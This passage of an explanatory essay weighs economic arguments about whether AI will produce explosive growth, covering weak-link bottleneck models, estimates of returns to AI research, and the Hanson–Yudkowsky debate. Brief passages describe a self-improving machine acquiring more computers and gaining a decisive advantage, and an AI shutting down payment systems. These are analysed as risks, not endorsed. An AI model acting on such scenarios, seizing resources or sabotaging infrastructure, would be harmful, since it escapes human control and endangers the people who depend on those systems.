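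That 87% is much less reliable than it looks. It falls to 57% if σ is 0.1 and rises to 134% if σ is 0.5, which would mean that productivity had fallen. If automation was only half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, the machines' lead could be as small as 0.1 points a year, and Jones and Tonetti give no figure for lost growth in that case. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk they gave in February, puts automation's share of past growth at around half. It would still be surprising if automation had mattered little.

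The finding also makes it harder to downplay AI. If most growth came from giving machines new tasks, a technology that can take over many more tasks may be well suited to raising growth.

### Two futures from one model

To look ahead, Jones and Tonetti let automation speed up research as well as production. New ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output pays for more research. They ran this model at two speeds.

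If machines everywhere keep improving at their historical pace, growth climbs from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and Americans in 2060 would be 13% richer than if growth had stayed constant. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030, approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless people must always do some essential tasks. Infinite income is impossible, so something outside the model would have to limit growth by then. Jones's slides from May have newer figures, with growth of 13% by 2040 in the fast case.

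The fast case starts with growth of 4.2% a year. American output per hour has grown at about half that rate since late 2019, so the economy as a whole is not yet behaving like the computer industry.

Jones and Tonetti measure how strongly growth feeds on itself with a number they call Φ. If Φ is below 1, growth eventually settles at a steady rate, and if it is above 1, growth explodes. They give a rough formula:

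Φ ≈ (rate at which people improve + automation rate ÷ (1 − σ)) ÷ growth rate of output

They assume that people get better at their tasks by 0.5% a year. Private businesses automate 1.7% of their remaining tasks each year, and their output grows by 3% a year, including population growth. With σ at 0.3, Φ is about 0.98, and a fuller calculation gives 0.95. For the computer industry, Φ is about 2.

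A value of 0.95 is uncomfortably close to 1. Setting σ to 0.5 in the rough formula, with nothing else changed, raises Φ to 1.3, and even the historical pattern then ends in an explosion. Even with Φ at 0.95, growth approaches a steady 19% a year, although it takes a very long time to get there. The model therefore supports a slow start much more strongly than a modest finish. Jones doesn't claim otherwise, and told his audience that changes that take thirty years instead of five can still be very large.

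### Effectors and intelligence

Konrad Kording, a neuroscientist, and Ioana Marinescu, an economist, reach a similar conclusion in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work* (2025) by dividing the economy differently, into physical production and intelligence production. They borrow the word "effector" from robotics for anything that acts on the physical world, such as an arm or the shovel of an excavator. Intelligence helps effectors waste less effort, but once they waste none, more intelligence can't improve them further. In the same way, even a perfect dispatcher at the repair company could not get more than seven jobs a day out of a van.

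Not all skilled mental work counts as intelligence production on this definition. Surgery and classroom teaching require a person to be physically present, so Kording and Marinescu class them as physical. AI might write excellent lessons, but someone still has to get the children to do them. The COVID-19 pandemic showed how much that matters, since school districts that taught online did significantly worse. Even so, 60% of workers could work remotely at the height of the pandemic, and Kording and Marinescu allow that AI may eventually do everything a person can do remotely.

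The supply of intelligence is also likely to grow much faster than the supply of workers and machines that carry out its instructions. By one estimate, the price of using AI for a given task halves about every six months. America's stock of capital services grew by 3.4% a year between 1987 and 2024, and its labour force grows by less than 1% a year. The price of industrial robots fell from over $100,000 in 1995 to about $20,000 in 2025, but the decline has slowed.

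The ceiling is uncertain and may be higher than "saturation" suggests. Suppose work that people can do remotely accounts for 60% of spending, which is not quite the same as 60% of workers. Unlimited intelligence would then multiply output by 2.5 if the elasticity of substitution, σ, is 0.5, and by about 8.5 if σ is 0.7.

Kording and Marinescu take their elasticity from a study by Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval of how easily manufacturers replace labour with capital. Jones and Tonetti put those estimates at 0.5 to 0.7. But factory workers do physical work as well as thinking, and modern machine tools contain computers, so the study doesn't measure the trade-off between thinking and physical work. The two are plausibly complements, but how strongly is a guess. Substitution may be easier than the factory figures suggest, since a video call can replace a flight and a better design can save steel.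 It may also be harder, since jobs like plumbing still need someone to do the physical work.

The strength of the bottleneck also affects wages. In the main simulation, wages rise as AI takes over the first intelligence tasks, because everyone becomes more productive, and then fall as displaced workers crowd into physical jobs. If the bottleneck is weaker, meaning that physical and intelligence products replace each other more easily, output rises further but wages fall more steeply once automation is far advanced. This would hurt workers who have only their labour to sell, at least until AI has taken over all the intelligence tasks.

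### Slow sectors and unwilling cities

Tyler Cowen's argument depends less on any single number. Cowen (2025), *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*, starts from the cost disease, an idea that comes from William Baumol and William Bowen's work on the performing arts. Sectors that improve slowly tend to take up a growing share of the economy. A family might spend $50 a week on software and $50 on childcare. If the price of software falls by 90% and the family doubles its use, its software bill drops to $10, and childcare makes up five-sixths of its spending on the two. If software prices then halve, the family saves only $5 a week on what it already uses. Each advance in the fast sector is worth less than the one before, because less money is left there to save.

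Cowen expects the large, slow sectors, many of them run or subsidised by government, to be bad at using AI. He points to meetings of university faculty senates as evidence. If AI produces ten times as many good ideas for drugs, patients will still have to wait for the US Food and Drug Administration to review them. He also thinks that people will soon be the weakest members of teams that include AI, and that most of a highly intelligent model's ability is wasted when it has to explain its work to an ordinary committee.

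But the growing share of slow sectors shows only that technology has not improved them much yet. If AI learned to look after children or run a hospital ward, the cost disease would make the gain larger, because s in the formula would be large. A firm whose workers slow down its machines also has a strong motive to reorganize the work so that the machines depend on them less. Cowen's argument is strongest where the law or customers require a person, as with drug approval.

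He estimates that AI will add half a percentage point a year to growth, but calls this "very much a guess". Over thirty years, that would make people about 16% richer than they would otherwise have been. He notes that electricity arguably took up to forty years to spread, and that economic growth has stayed remarkably close to 2% for reasons he can't fully explain. That steadiness is a good reason to distrust confident forecasts of 20% growth, but it comes from a period when every new machine still needed people to do the rest of the work, and AI may change that.

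In *Superintelligence Isn't Enough*, the political scientist Francis Fukuyama describes a talk in which an engineer from a leading AI company suggested that human-level machines would soon be able to bring clean drinking water to struggling cities in poor countries. Fukuyama replies that everyone already knows what a good water system looks like, and he lists obstacles that research can't remove. Residents don't want to pay more for water, and unionised workers at the water authority fear for their jobs. Shopkeepers object to having the street dug up, and the finance minister has other priorities. In some cities, armed gangs buy water where it is cheap and resell it at extortionate prices, and they will fight to keep the trade.

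This is a convincing reply to the engineer, but Fukuyama goes too far when he says that a superintelligent machine would have no way of overcoming these problems. People have overcome them in many cities, usually by bargaining, buying off the losers or waiting for a crisis, and more skill at these things might help. Cheaper technology also changes the politics. A finance minister who can't afford a water system might afford one at a tenth of the price. Sometimes technology makes the quarrel irrelevant, as when mobile phones spread through countries whose state telephone companies had never managed to lay enough cable. But the gangs may hire clever advisers too, and all of these changes happen more slowly than software improves.

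### Can research clear the bottlenecks?

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) found that experts' forecasts differ mainly because they disagree about what highly capable systems would do to the economy, and less because they disagree about how fast AI will progress. Economists and AI researchers could therefore agree about what AI will soon be able to do and still disagree about growth.

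Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, thinks that Jones and Tonetti's model leaves out much of what makes AI unusual. In their model, research adds to a single stock of ideas, which improves work on every task according to a fixed pattern. Coey argues that companies would instead aim their research at whatever was holding them back. If testing drugs became the bottleneck, for example, the rewards for faster tests would rise sharply. This is a sound criticism of the model, but businesses have had strong incentives to fix their worst bottlenecks since 1950, and growth still stayed near 2%. To speed up growth, targeting bottlenecks would have to work much better with AI than it did without it.

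Coey also suggests adding digital workers to the model as a third input whose numbers can grow much faster than the human population. Slow-growing human labour is the main constraint in Jones and Tonetti's simulations, so adding digital workers could make a large difference. But they would help only with tasks they can do, and extra digital programmers could not cover a night shift on a dementia ward.

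Coey's most interesting point is that the numbers the model treats as fixed may change. One measures how much existing ideas help or hinder the search for new ones, and another measures how much extra research effort yields. Jones and Tonetti take both from earlier work on human researchers, but AI that can read everything and pick more promising experiments might change them. Coey admits that such extensions are easier to suggest than to build. He also notes that the model doesn't separately represent AI that improves AI, which is central to the compounding view.

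Peter McCluskey, an investor, disputes the forecast in Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026). He predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040, mainly because he expects robots to match a typical human at general labour by about the end of this decade. Jones and Tonetti name some tasks that seem likely to need people for several decades, such as rewiring a renovated building or running a kindergarten class. McCluskey thinks that by about 2030 machines will do better than people at whichever of these tasks growth requires. He says weak links will remain, but they will be things like energy instead of human labour, and σ will then cease to matter.

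McCluskey is right that the kind of weak link matters a great deal. Human labour improves slowly, and no company can hire another million experienced electricians by next year. If robots could build power stations, energy shortages would be much easier to relieve. But σ would still determine how far a shortage of energy held back everything else. McCluskey's timetable also assumes that the length of the jobs AI can finish will grow for physical work as researchers have found it does for computer tasks. He says the remaining work in robotics is mostly ordinary hardware engineering, but Kording and Marinescu would reply that ordinary hardware improves slowly. Jones offers self-driving cars as a warning, since they are still spreading more than twenty years after the American defence agency DARPA held its 2005 race for driverless vehicles.

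The two sides disagree less about the long run than their forecasts suggest. Jones and Tonetti accept that if machines eventually take over every essential task, growth explodes because no weak link remains. If people must always do 3% of tasks, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people improve at them, which Jones and Tonetti put at 0.5% a year. But if machines improve at the historical pace, these two futures look the same for the next 75 years, so decades of ordinary growth figures would be almost no evidence of which one was coming.

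### AI at work so far

Kording and Marinescu collected the early evidence on AI's effect on output. In studies of particular jobs, generative AI raised productivity by between 15% and 56%. Studies of whole workforces found much smaller gains. In a national American survey from late 2024, people who used generative AI reported that it saved them 5.4% of their working time, or 1.4% across all workers. Danish administrative records showed no effect on employment when firms adopted chatbots, and workers who used the chatbots saved about 3% of their time.

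Most of the gap between 5.4% and 1.4% exists because most workers weren't using the tools, so it isn't evidence of the saturation that Kording and Marinescu see in the small totals. In another report they cite, only 5% of firms had successfully introduced AI tools built for their own business, while 40% had introduced general ones. That could mean bottlenecks inside firms are severe, or just that the tools were new and clumsy. All these studies also tested models far weaker than those of 2026, and the weaker models may not have come close to the ceiling that the formula describes.

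Weak links could still explain the drop from 56% in one job to 3% in an ordinary working week. Someone who drafts letters in half the time gains little if drafting takes an hour a week and meetings and phone calls fill the rest. To tell a bottleneck from slow adoption, researchers would have to follow firms that use AI heavily and check whether their output of finished products grows as fast as the work AI speeds up. If drafts or code multiply while finished products barely increase, weak links are the more likely explanation.

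Radiology is a small test of this kind. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, one of the inventors of modern AI, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because machines would soon read scans better. Jones notes that there are now more radiologists than in 2016, and that they earn more. Reading scans is only part of the job, and a machine that speeds it up can make the rest of a radiologist's time more valuable. Jones expects taxi drivers to do worse, because driving is nearly all they do and a machine may do all of it.

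Mert Demirer, Andrey Fradkin and Nadav Tadelis found that the price of machine intelligence has fallen roughly a thousandfold, according to the abstract of their study printed in Taylor (2026), *Summer 2026 Journal of Economic Perspectives Freely Available Online*. Over the same years, productivity growth across the American economy was ordinary. This is evidence against the view that cheap intelligence by itself would transform the economy within a few years, but it doesn't settle what would happen if intelligence also became much better.

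Forecasts built on the early evidence vary widely. Jones and Tonetti cite a 2024 estimate by Daron Acemoglu that AI will add less than 0.1 percentage points to annual productivity growth over the next decade. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel disputed some of his data choices and arrived at 0.7 points. Even the larger figure is far from explosive growth, but it would raise productivity growth in private business by more than half from its average of 1.2% a year since 1950.

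Jones warns, as few other economists in this debate have, that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may make its harms arrive sooner. Nearly all the links have to improve before output can rise sharply, while an attacker needs to break only one. A program that is superhuman at writing software can't staff a hospital or lay a water main, but it might be able to shut down the payment system that both depend on.

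## The compounding view: intelligence improves its own means of growth

People who expect an intelligence explosion care most about the research that improves AI, which Jones and Tonetti's model does not single out. If machines took over that research, every improvement they made to AI would also make them better researchers.

The British mathematician I. J. Good gave this idea its best-known form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

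Good's definition guarantees that the machine is a better designer than people, but not that the improvements will keep coming. The machine might design a successor 50% better than itself, that successor might manage only another 10%, and the next one only 2%. The philosopher David Chalmers called the missing premise the proportionality thesis. It holds that a machine more intelligent by some amount can design machines more intelligent by the same amount.

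In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky treated this premise as a question about investment, asking how much new thinking power a machine gains when it uses its present thinking power to improve itself. He illustrated this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi ran in Chicago in 1942. In a chain reaction, k is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1, but its speed also depends on how long each round takes. Fermi's reactor had a k of 1.0006, and its neutrons doubled every two minutes because a small share of them emerged only after a delay. Without the delay, the same k would have doubled them every tenth of a second.

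Yudkowsky sketched what different returns would mean for AI. With low returns, machines use up the easy improvements, and a million copies of a genius achieve little more than one. With returns slightly above the threshold, machine labour gradually speeds up an economy in which no single machine matters much. With very high returns, one machine rewrites its software, gets more computers and soon surpasses everyone else. Yudkowsky thinks high returns are likely. He argues that farmers, scientists and engineers have reinvested their gains for thousands of years, but always with the same brains, whereas a machine could use its gains to improve its own brain.

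The record of chess programs can support either high or low returns, depending on the scale. People who expect low returns often point out that each doubling of computing power adds a roughly constant number of points to a program's rating. But the philosopher Toby Ord notes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that chess ratings are logarithmic. Every 400 points multiply a player's odds of winning by ten, so the odds grow exponentially when the rating rises steadily.

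In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom expressed the argument as a ratio. The rate at which a system's intelligence improves equals the "optimisation power" applied to it, meaning the skilled effort put into improving it, divided by its "recalcitrance", meaning how hard it is to improve further. People supply nearly all the effort at first. Once the machine supplies most of it, the effort grows as the machine becomes more able. If doubling the machine's ability doubles the effort it supplies, and improvement gets no harder, its ability grows by the same percentage every year. If improvement gets easier, that percentage rises. Bostrom worried that a fast enough rise in intelligence would give one project a decisive advantage.

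Progress alone is weak evidence about recalcitrance, so any useful measure of returns has to compare progress with the effort behind it. In many industries costs have fallen by a steady percentage each year, but this progress may have needed ever more effort as improvements became harder to find. *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production*, a blog post on Bostrom's ratio, cites a 2013 study by Nagy and colleagues of industries like these, where production doubled in less time than costs took to halve.

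### What machines gain without being any cleverer

Training another human expert takes years, but a company that has trained one capable model can run as many copies as its computers allow. Second Thoughts' *Intermediate Superintelligence* lists further advantages that a machine would have over an equally intelligent person. It would not get tired or ill, and it might share memories directly with other machines. If only one machine on a team understood some part of a project, the others could copy it, memories included, instead of waiting for its help. Copying would also carry over any tacit knowledge the machine had learned, such as the caretaker's ear for a failing bearing.

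Machines may also think faster. Yudkowsky stresses that many discoveries have to come in order. For example, nobody could have invented the transistor before somebody discovered electricity. Hiring more people doesn't speed up such a sequence much, but faster people would. Speed helps less when researchers have to wait for equipment. Yudkowsky concedes that astronomers who thought twice as fast might still be held up waiting for telescope time, whereas mathematicians would get through far more work.

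A million copies of one researcher would do less than a million times the work, because some would duplicate what others were doing. Economists usually assume that this kind of loss is substantial. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) assumes that a hundred times as many researchers make progress only about thirty times as fast. It mentions a study by Ekerdt and Wu that attributes around half of the apparent loss to a fall in average ability as research expands to include less talented people. Copies of a machine would all be equally able, but identical minds might be especially prone to having the same ideas at the same time.

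### The mathematics of the loop

Suppose that AI does all the research on AI, and that the number of computers stays fixed. Let A stand for the efficiency of the software, meaning how much research a given computer can do. Recent models of the loop start from an equation that Charles Jones published in 1995:

growth rate of A = δ × L^λ × A^(−β)

L is the amount of research labour and δ is a constant. λ is the gain from more researchers, so doubling them multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ. β is the rate at which ideas get harder to find, so each doubling of A divides the growth rate by 2^β. When AI does all the work, the research labour is the number of computers, C, times their efficiency, A. Putting C × A in place of L gives

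growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ−β)

If the return on research effort, r = λ/β, is above 1, each improvement raises the growth rate and the loop accelerates.

If β = 1 and r = 1.2, then λ is also 1.2. When A doubles, the larger workforce multiplies the growth rate by 2^1.2, but new ideas become harder to find, which halves it. The growth rate therefore rises by a factor of 2^0.2, or 1.15, and the next doubling takes 0.87 times as long. Because the doubling times shrink by a constant factor, they add up to a finite total, 1/(1 − 0.87), or about 7.7 times the first. With r at 0.8, each doubling takes 1.15 times as long as the last, so growth slows. The table assumes that the first doubling takes a year and that A has no ceiling.

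| r (with β = 1) | Time for each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings | Time for all doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.15 times as long | 20 years | endless |
| 1 | the same | 10 years | endless |
| 1.2 | 0.87 times as long | 5.8 years | 7.7 years |
| 2 | half as long | 2 years | 2 years |

With an r of 0.8, the software still becomes about a thousand times as efficient within twenty years on the same computers, so growth can be large before it fades.

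The r = 1.2 case uses a λ of 1.2, which means that two researchers do more than twice the work of one. Economists normally rule this out. If λ is 1 and β is 0.83, r is still 1.2, but each doubling takes 0.89 times as long as the last and the whole series takes 9.2 times as long as the first doubling, so the explosion is a little slower but otherwise the same.

### Estimates of r

Economists use r for the number of times AI's efficiency doubles with each doubling of research effort. AI does not yet do all of its own research, so they estimate r from the years in which people did it. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), Karthik Tadepalli of GovAI, an AI policy research group, estimates that r is 1.07. By his figures, better algorithms make AI about 2.5 times as efficient each year, while the staff of leading AI companies grows about 2.4-fold.

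Tadepalli compares this with estimates by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, by Davidson and Thomas Houlden, by Ege Erdil and colleagues, and by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill.

| Estimate | Evidence | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Tadepalli | mainly language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Davidson and Houlden | computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
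| Ho and Whitfill | computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Eth and Davidson | several fields | none given | 1–4 |

Most of the central values are above 1, but most of the ranges extend below it. The loop would die out at the bottom of Tadepalli's range and lead to explosive growth within a few doublings at the top.

These figures may also be too high for a world with a fixed number of computers. While the researchers were making software more efficient, their companies were also buying far more hardware. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that computing power for the largest training runs has grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010. Some of the progress attributed to researchers in these figures probably came from the extra experiments that this hardware allowed.

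Tadepalli cites a more worrying result by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who retrained older AI models with and without particular innovations. They could account for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but a factor of 2,700 came from changes whose benefit depends on how much computing power is used. The remaining changes improved efficiency about 2.6-fold over the eleven years. If that were the true rate of progress on fixed hardware, r would be around 0.1. This is probably too pessimistic, since researchers could keep finding improvements that pay off at today's very large scale. But the result means that one of the main inputs to r is uncertain by a factor of ten.

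### Are ideas getting harder to find?

In other parts of the economy, research has clearly become harder, as *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb, 2020) shows. By MacAskill and Moorhouse's summary, research effort has grown roughly 20-fold since 1930, while the pace of technological progress has stayed about the same. For the economy as a whole, Bloom et al. estimate β at 3.1 if λ is 1, which makes r about 0.3. Machines that did all the world's research but improved only as fast as the average technology would not set off an explosion.

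Ideas can get harder to find while r stays well above 1. Bloom and his colleagues found that doubling the number of transistors on a chip takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Research productivity fell, but an 18-fold increase is only a little over four doublings of research effort, and the number of transistors on a chip doubled roughly twenty times in the same period. Each doubling of effort therefore came with about five doublings of transistors, so r for chips was about 5. If the researchers had run on these chips and needed nothing else, there would have been an intelligence explosion even though research productivity was falling.

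AI software seems to lie between chips and the average technology, and uncomfortably close to the threshold.

### Would scarce computers break the loop?

AI researchers test their ideas by training models, which takes a great deal of computing power. Second Thoughts mentions a report that companies with more processors per employee find it easier to recruit researchers, which suggests that researchers expect processors to be scarce. Even if AI supplied unlimited thinking, researchers would still have to wait for processors to test their ideas.

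If thinking and experiments each account for half the cost of AI research, and σ between them is 0.5, the formula for weak links implies that unlimited free thinking would at most double the pace of research. If σ is 0.8, the pace could rise 16-fold, and if σ is above 1, there would be no limit. Tadepalli reports that Whitfill and Cheryl Wu's estimates of this σ range from no substitution to easy substitution.

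More efficient software could relieve the shortage, because the same processors could then train more models of a given ability. An AI company that made its software ten times as efficient could run ten times as many small experiments. This doesn't help if a new idea can be tested only in a full-size training run, since such runs will use whatever hardware there is. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that researchers who could spend the equivalent of millions of years choosing and analysing experiments would design them far better. The gain might be large, but nobody knows how wasteful current experiments are. Second Thoughts leaves open whether a superintelligent AI would speed up AI research threefold or a thousandfold, depending on how many breakthroughs human researchers are missing in data they already have.

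### Ceilings, and the time each round takes

When r is above 1 in the equation, efficiency becomes infinite on a particular date. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen, and he asks in his paper what would stop it.

Ord thinks a machine might reach a ceiling on intelligence well before it ran out of conceivable improvements. The best possible neural network might be far from the best possible mind, and the available training data may lack what a machine would need to learn certain skills. Even a perfect reasoner would have to do experiments and could lose a game in which its opponent started with most of the pieces. MacAskill and Moorhouse think there is a lot of room below the ceiling. They cite a rough estimate that AI models need about 100,000 times as much computation as a person to learn what they know, and think the human brain is itself far from the limit.

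Ord's more original point concerns the generation time, his term for how long one round of the loop takes. Rewriting the instructions and tools around a model might take seconds, training a new model takes months, and developing a new kind of chip-making machine can take decades. He proves that, however large the improvement per round, growth can reach infinity by a fixed date only if the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough.

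This removes the infinity, but growth could still be alarmingly fast. Suppose r is 1.2, β is 1 and the first doubling takes a year, as in the table. Suppose also that each new generation of AI doubles efficiency but takes at least a month to build. The doublings speed up for about seven years, by which time the software is some 260,000 times as efficient as at the start. After that, efficiency doubles every month, or about 4,000-fold each year, until it nears a ceiling. Ord expects much the same sequence: growth speeds up as machines replace people, continues at a steady pace set by the machines, and then levels off. He adds that AI could be dangerous even if growth didn't follow this pattern. If AI only made research ten times as fast, companies would make a decade's progress every year.

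He also warns that no measurement taken over a limited period can show whether a process will explode, because the returns might change later. An r of 1.2 today is some evidence, but not proof, that the loop will accelerate.

### Many weak researchers or a few strong ones

Calculations based on efficiency alone assume that only the total amount of research labour matters. In Tadepalli's example, this implausibly implies that enough first-year computer science students would be better at AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

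Tadepalli therefore separates two kinds of progress. In his model, capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much of that work it gets done with a given amount of computing power. An explosion needs both to improve quickly. If a laboratory has a hundred kinds of task and AI can do ninety of them, making AI faster at those ninety helps less and less, because people still have to do the other ten. Teaching AI the other ten without making it more efficient doesn't help for long either, because the same computers then have to do more work.

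Tadepalli already had an estimate of the return to efficiency, an r of 1.07. To estimate the return to capability, he used data from METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models. METR measures the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would take. On recent figures, this length has doubled about every four months. From the lengths of METR's 96 tasks, Tadepalli calculates that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only people could do before. He attributes a little under half of the trend to better software and the rest to bigger computers. This gives a return to capability of 3.45, well above 1.

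All these inputs are uncertain, so Tadepalli drew 200,000 sets of values at random from the ranges he considered plausible. An explosion followed in 49% of them. The return to capability was high enough in 85% and the return to efficiency in only 56%. He warns against reading 49% as the probability of an explosion, since it depends on the ranges he chose. He is more confident that efficiency is the tighter constraint, which held in 80% of the draws.

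Even that may be too confident. METR's tasks are fairly routine computer work, and Ord thinks a model could complete such tasks of any length and still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning. If the work left to people is the sort that METR doesn't test, AI will take it over more slowly than Tadepalli assumes, and capability could become the tighter constraint.

His model also leaves out the computing power that experiments need, which makes an explosion look easier than it may be. But it makes an explosion look harder by leaving out machines that can judge better than any human which research to pursue. People who expect very fast progress rely heavily on such machines in their arguments.

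### From better AI to better everything

MacAskill and Moorhouse give roughly even odds that AI research would accelerate itself in this way once machines did it. Even if it didn't, they think technology in general would speed up enormously, because the total amount of thinking going into research would still grow so fast.

Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the cost of running AI at a given level of ability falls about tenfold each year and that the available computing power grows about 2.5-fold, so the number of AI workers could grow 25-fold a year. They describe this as 600 times faster than the growth of human effort, comparing yearly percentages (2,400% against 4%). If we count doublings instead, AI effort still grows about 80 times as fast. The tenfold figure is also generous, because the price of using AI falls partly through cheaper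 hardware. Tadepalli cites an estimate that excludes this effect, in which algorithms alone cut the computing needed about 3.2-fold a year. At that rate, the workforce would grow about eightfold a year.

The rest of the argument has some margin for error. By their calculation, a century of technological progress in ten years would need about 600 times as much research effort by the end of the decade, or roughly one doubling a year. In their conservative case, the computing power used for training stops growing, no self-sustaining loop appears, and AI research effort, once it matches the human total, grows only fivefold a year. Over a decade that is a ten-million-fold increase, which in their model produces more than 300 years of progress at the usual rate.

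This conclusion doesn't require r to be above 1 for technology as a whole. MacAskill and Moorhouse use figures from Bloom and his colleagues that imply an r of about 0.3, so better technology would not sustain the acceleration by itself. The acceleration comes from the enormous supply of AI researchers, and it would fade when that supply stopped growing so fast.

But a model fitted to a century in which research effort grew about 4% a year is a poor guide to what a ten-million-fold increase would do. In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse instead assume that each doubling of effort adds the same fixed amount to the growth rate. Technology then advances at about 20% a year, roughly thirteen times the usual rate, before accounting for ideas getting harder to find. They concede that a century of technological progress in a decade is then no longer clearly likely.

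They also have to account for experiments that nobody can hurry, such as drug trials. They answer that the overall rate of progress is an average, so fast progress in mathematics, computing and simulation could make up for slow progress in medicine. That is true of a count of discoveries but less so of what people can buy, because weak links hold back the economy, and a century of progress in mathematics will not cure many patients by itself.

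### Hanson's objection

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, thinks the compounding view puts too much weight on one machine or one laboratory. In late 2008, he and Yudkowsky debated the question at length on a blog, in what people now call the "foom" debate, after Yudkowsky's word for a sudden leap in ability. Hanson argued that growth comes mostly from a very large number of small innovations, each worth little alone, which add up because firms buy, license and copy one another's work. A project that tried to improve itself in isolation would be competing with everyone else's combined improvements. It would do better to trade, which would spread its gains to others.

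This is Smith's pin workshop on a larger scale, and it doesn't depend on machines being stupid. Hanson expects machine intelligence to change the economy profoundly. He has modelled an economy in which firms can copy human minds onto computers, and concluded that it would double in size every few months. But he thinks the whole economy would speed up, so a clever machine's rivals would speed up along with it.

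Yudkowsky objects to Hanson's use of history because past innovations came one at a time from people whose brains no invention had improved, so they provide little evidence about a mind that can redesign itself. A better plough didn't make farmers better at inventing ploughs. If an AI found a better way of learning, it would get better at everything it learned, including AI research, and it could use the improvement without waiting for anyone to buy or copy it. Yudkowsky also distrusts arguments that pick one past trend and extend it, since some trends rose steadily, some grew explosively and others stalled. He would rather work out what caused each of them.

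That method would be better if anyone could carry it out, but nobody has yet measured the causes well enough. Events since 2008 partly support both Hanson and Yudkowsky. AI has improved through a long series of advances in chips, data and software, many of them published or quickly copied, and several companies have stayed close to one another. This fits Hanson's theory better than the idea of one brilliant project that leaves the world behind. But the resulting systems are very general. One model can write programs, prove theorems and answer legal questions, and training often improves many of these skills together, much as Yudkowsky would have expected.

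The most important part of Yudkowsky's case remains untested. Until recently, people did nearly all the work of improving AI, so we can't infer from the past two decades of progress how quickly AI would improve once AI did most of that work.

### How far the loop has closed

Companies now use AI to help build its successors, but Tadepalli complains that each publishes different statistics about it. Marina Favaro and Phillie Wright made one of the more systematic attempts to measure this work in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026), which covers the AI company Anthropic. They sorted the company's research on its models into 378 kinds of task, weighted each by the staff time it takes, and rated how far AI had automated it. But they published only overall shares, not the list of tasks or their ratings, so outsiders can't check the result task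 by task.

Even a reliable figure for the share of work that AI does would not directly give the speed-up, but the formula for weak links allows a rough estimate. Suppose AI did a quarter of a company's AI research instantly and for free, and σ between research tasks is 0.61, the value Tadepalli uses. Research would then go 1.6 times as fast if the staff who used to do that work sat idle, and 2.1 times as fast if they all moved to other tasks. If AI's share rose to 75%, these figures would be about 9 and 35. The true effect would presumably be smaller, since AI's work is neither instant nor free, though AI might also help with tasks that people still lead.

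So most of the acceleration would come late, after AI had taken over most of the work. Both sides should expect AI to have a modest effect on the pace of research while it does a quarter of the work or less, so seeing a modest effect at that stage is little evidence of what will happen at 75% or 95%.

Tom Cunningham and colleagues approach this more directly in *The economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026). They focus on measuring how strongly the parts of the loop respond to one another overall, whereas Tadepalli infers this from assumptions about individual tasks. An advantage of Tadepalli's method is that it can use data from before AI did much research.

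Better data on efficiency would help most in predicting whether an intelligence explosion will occur. In Tadepalli's simulations, an explosion never occurs when efficiency improves at rates in the slowest fifth of his range, but occurs 85% of the time in the fastest fifth. Knowing the true rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than knowing everything else in the model. AI companies could presumably work out much of this from their own records by checking how much computing power each new model needs to match the last one. Ord also suggests that governments consider requiring companies to report their generation times.

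## What higher ability is worth to people, firms and nations

Even if machines can keep making themselves more intelligent, the effect on the world depends on what extra intelligence achieves. People already differ in cognitive ability, and in some countries researchers can link test scores from youth with what people went on to do. The best records come from Sweden and Finland, whose armies for decades tested most young men.

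### What the tests measure

The Swedish army's test had four parts, covering reasoning, vocabulary, technical understanding and the ability to picture how a piece of metal would fold. People who do well on one part usually do well on the others, so psychologists combine the parts into one score. On the IQ scale, the average is 100 and the standard deviation, a measure of spread, is 15. About two-thirds of people score between 85 and 115, and about one in 44 scores above 130.

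An IQ score shows how a person ranks against others, not how much intelligence they have. Someone who scores 130 has done better than about 98% of people, but that doesn't make them 30% more intelligent than average.

Researchers usually describe the link between scores and success with a correlation, a number that is 0 if two things are unrelated and 1 if they rise together exactly. If the correlation is 0.3, people who score one standard deviation above the mean on the test are, on average, 0.3 standard deviations above the mean in their work. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation that the test accounts for, here 9%. Even with a share this small, an employer who chooses among many applicants can gain a good deal from using the test.

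### Doing a job well

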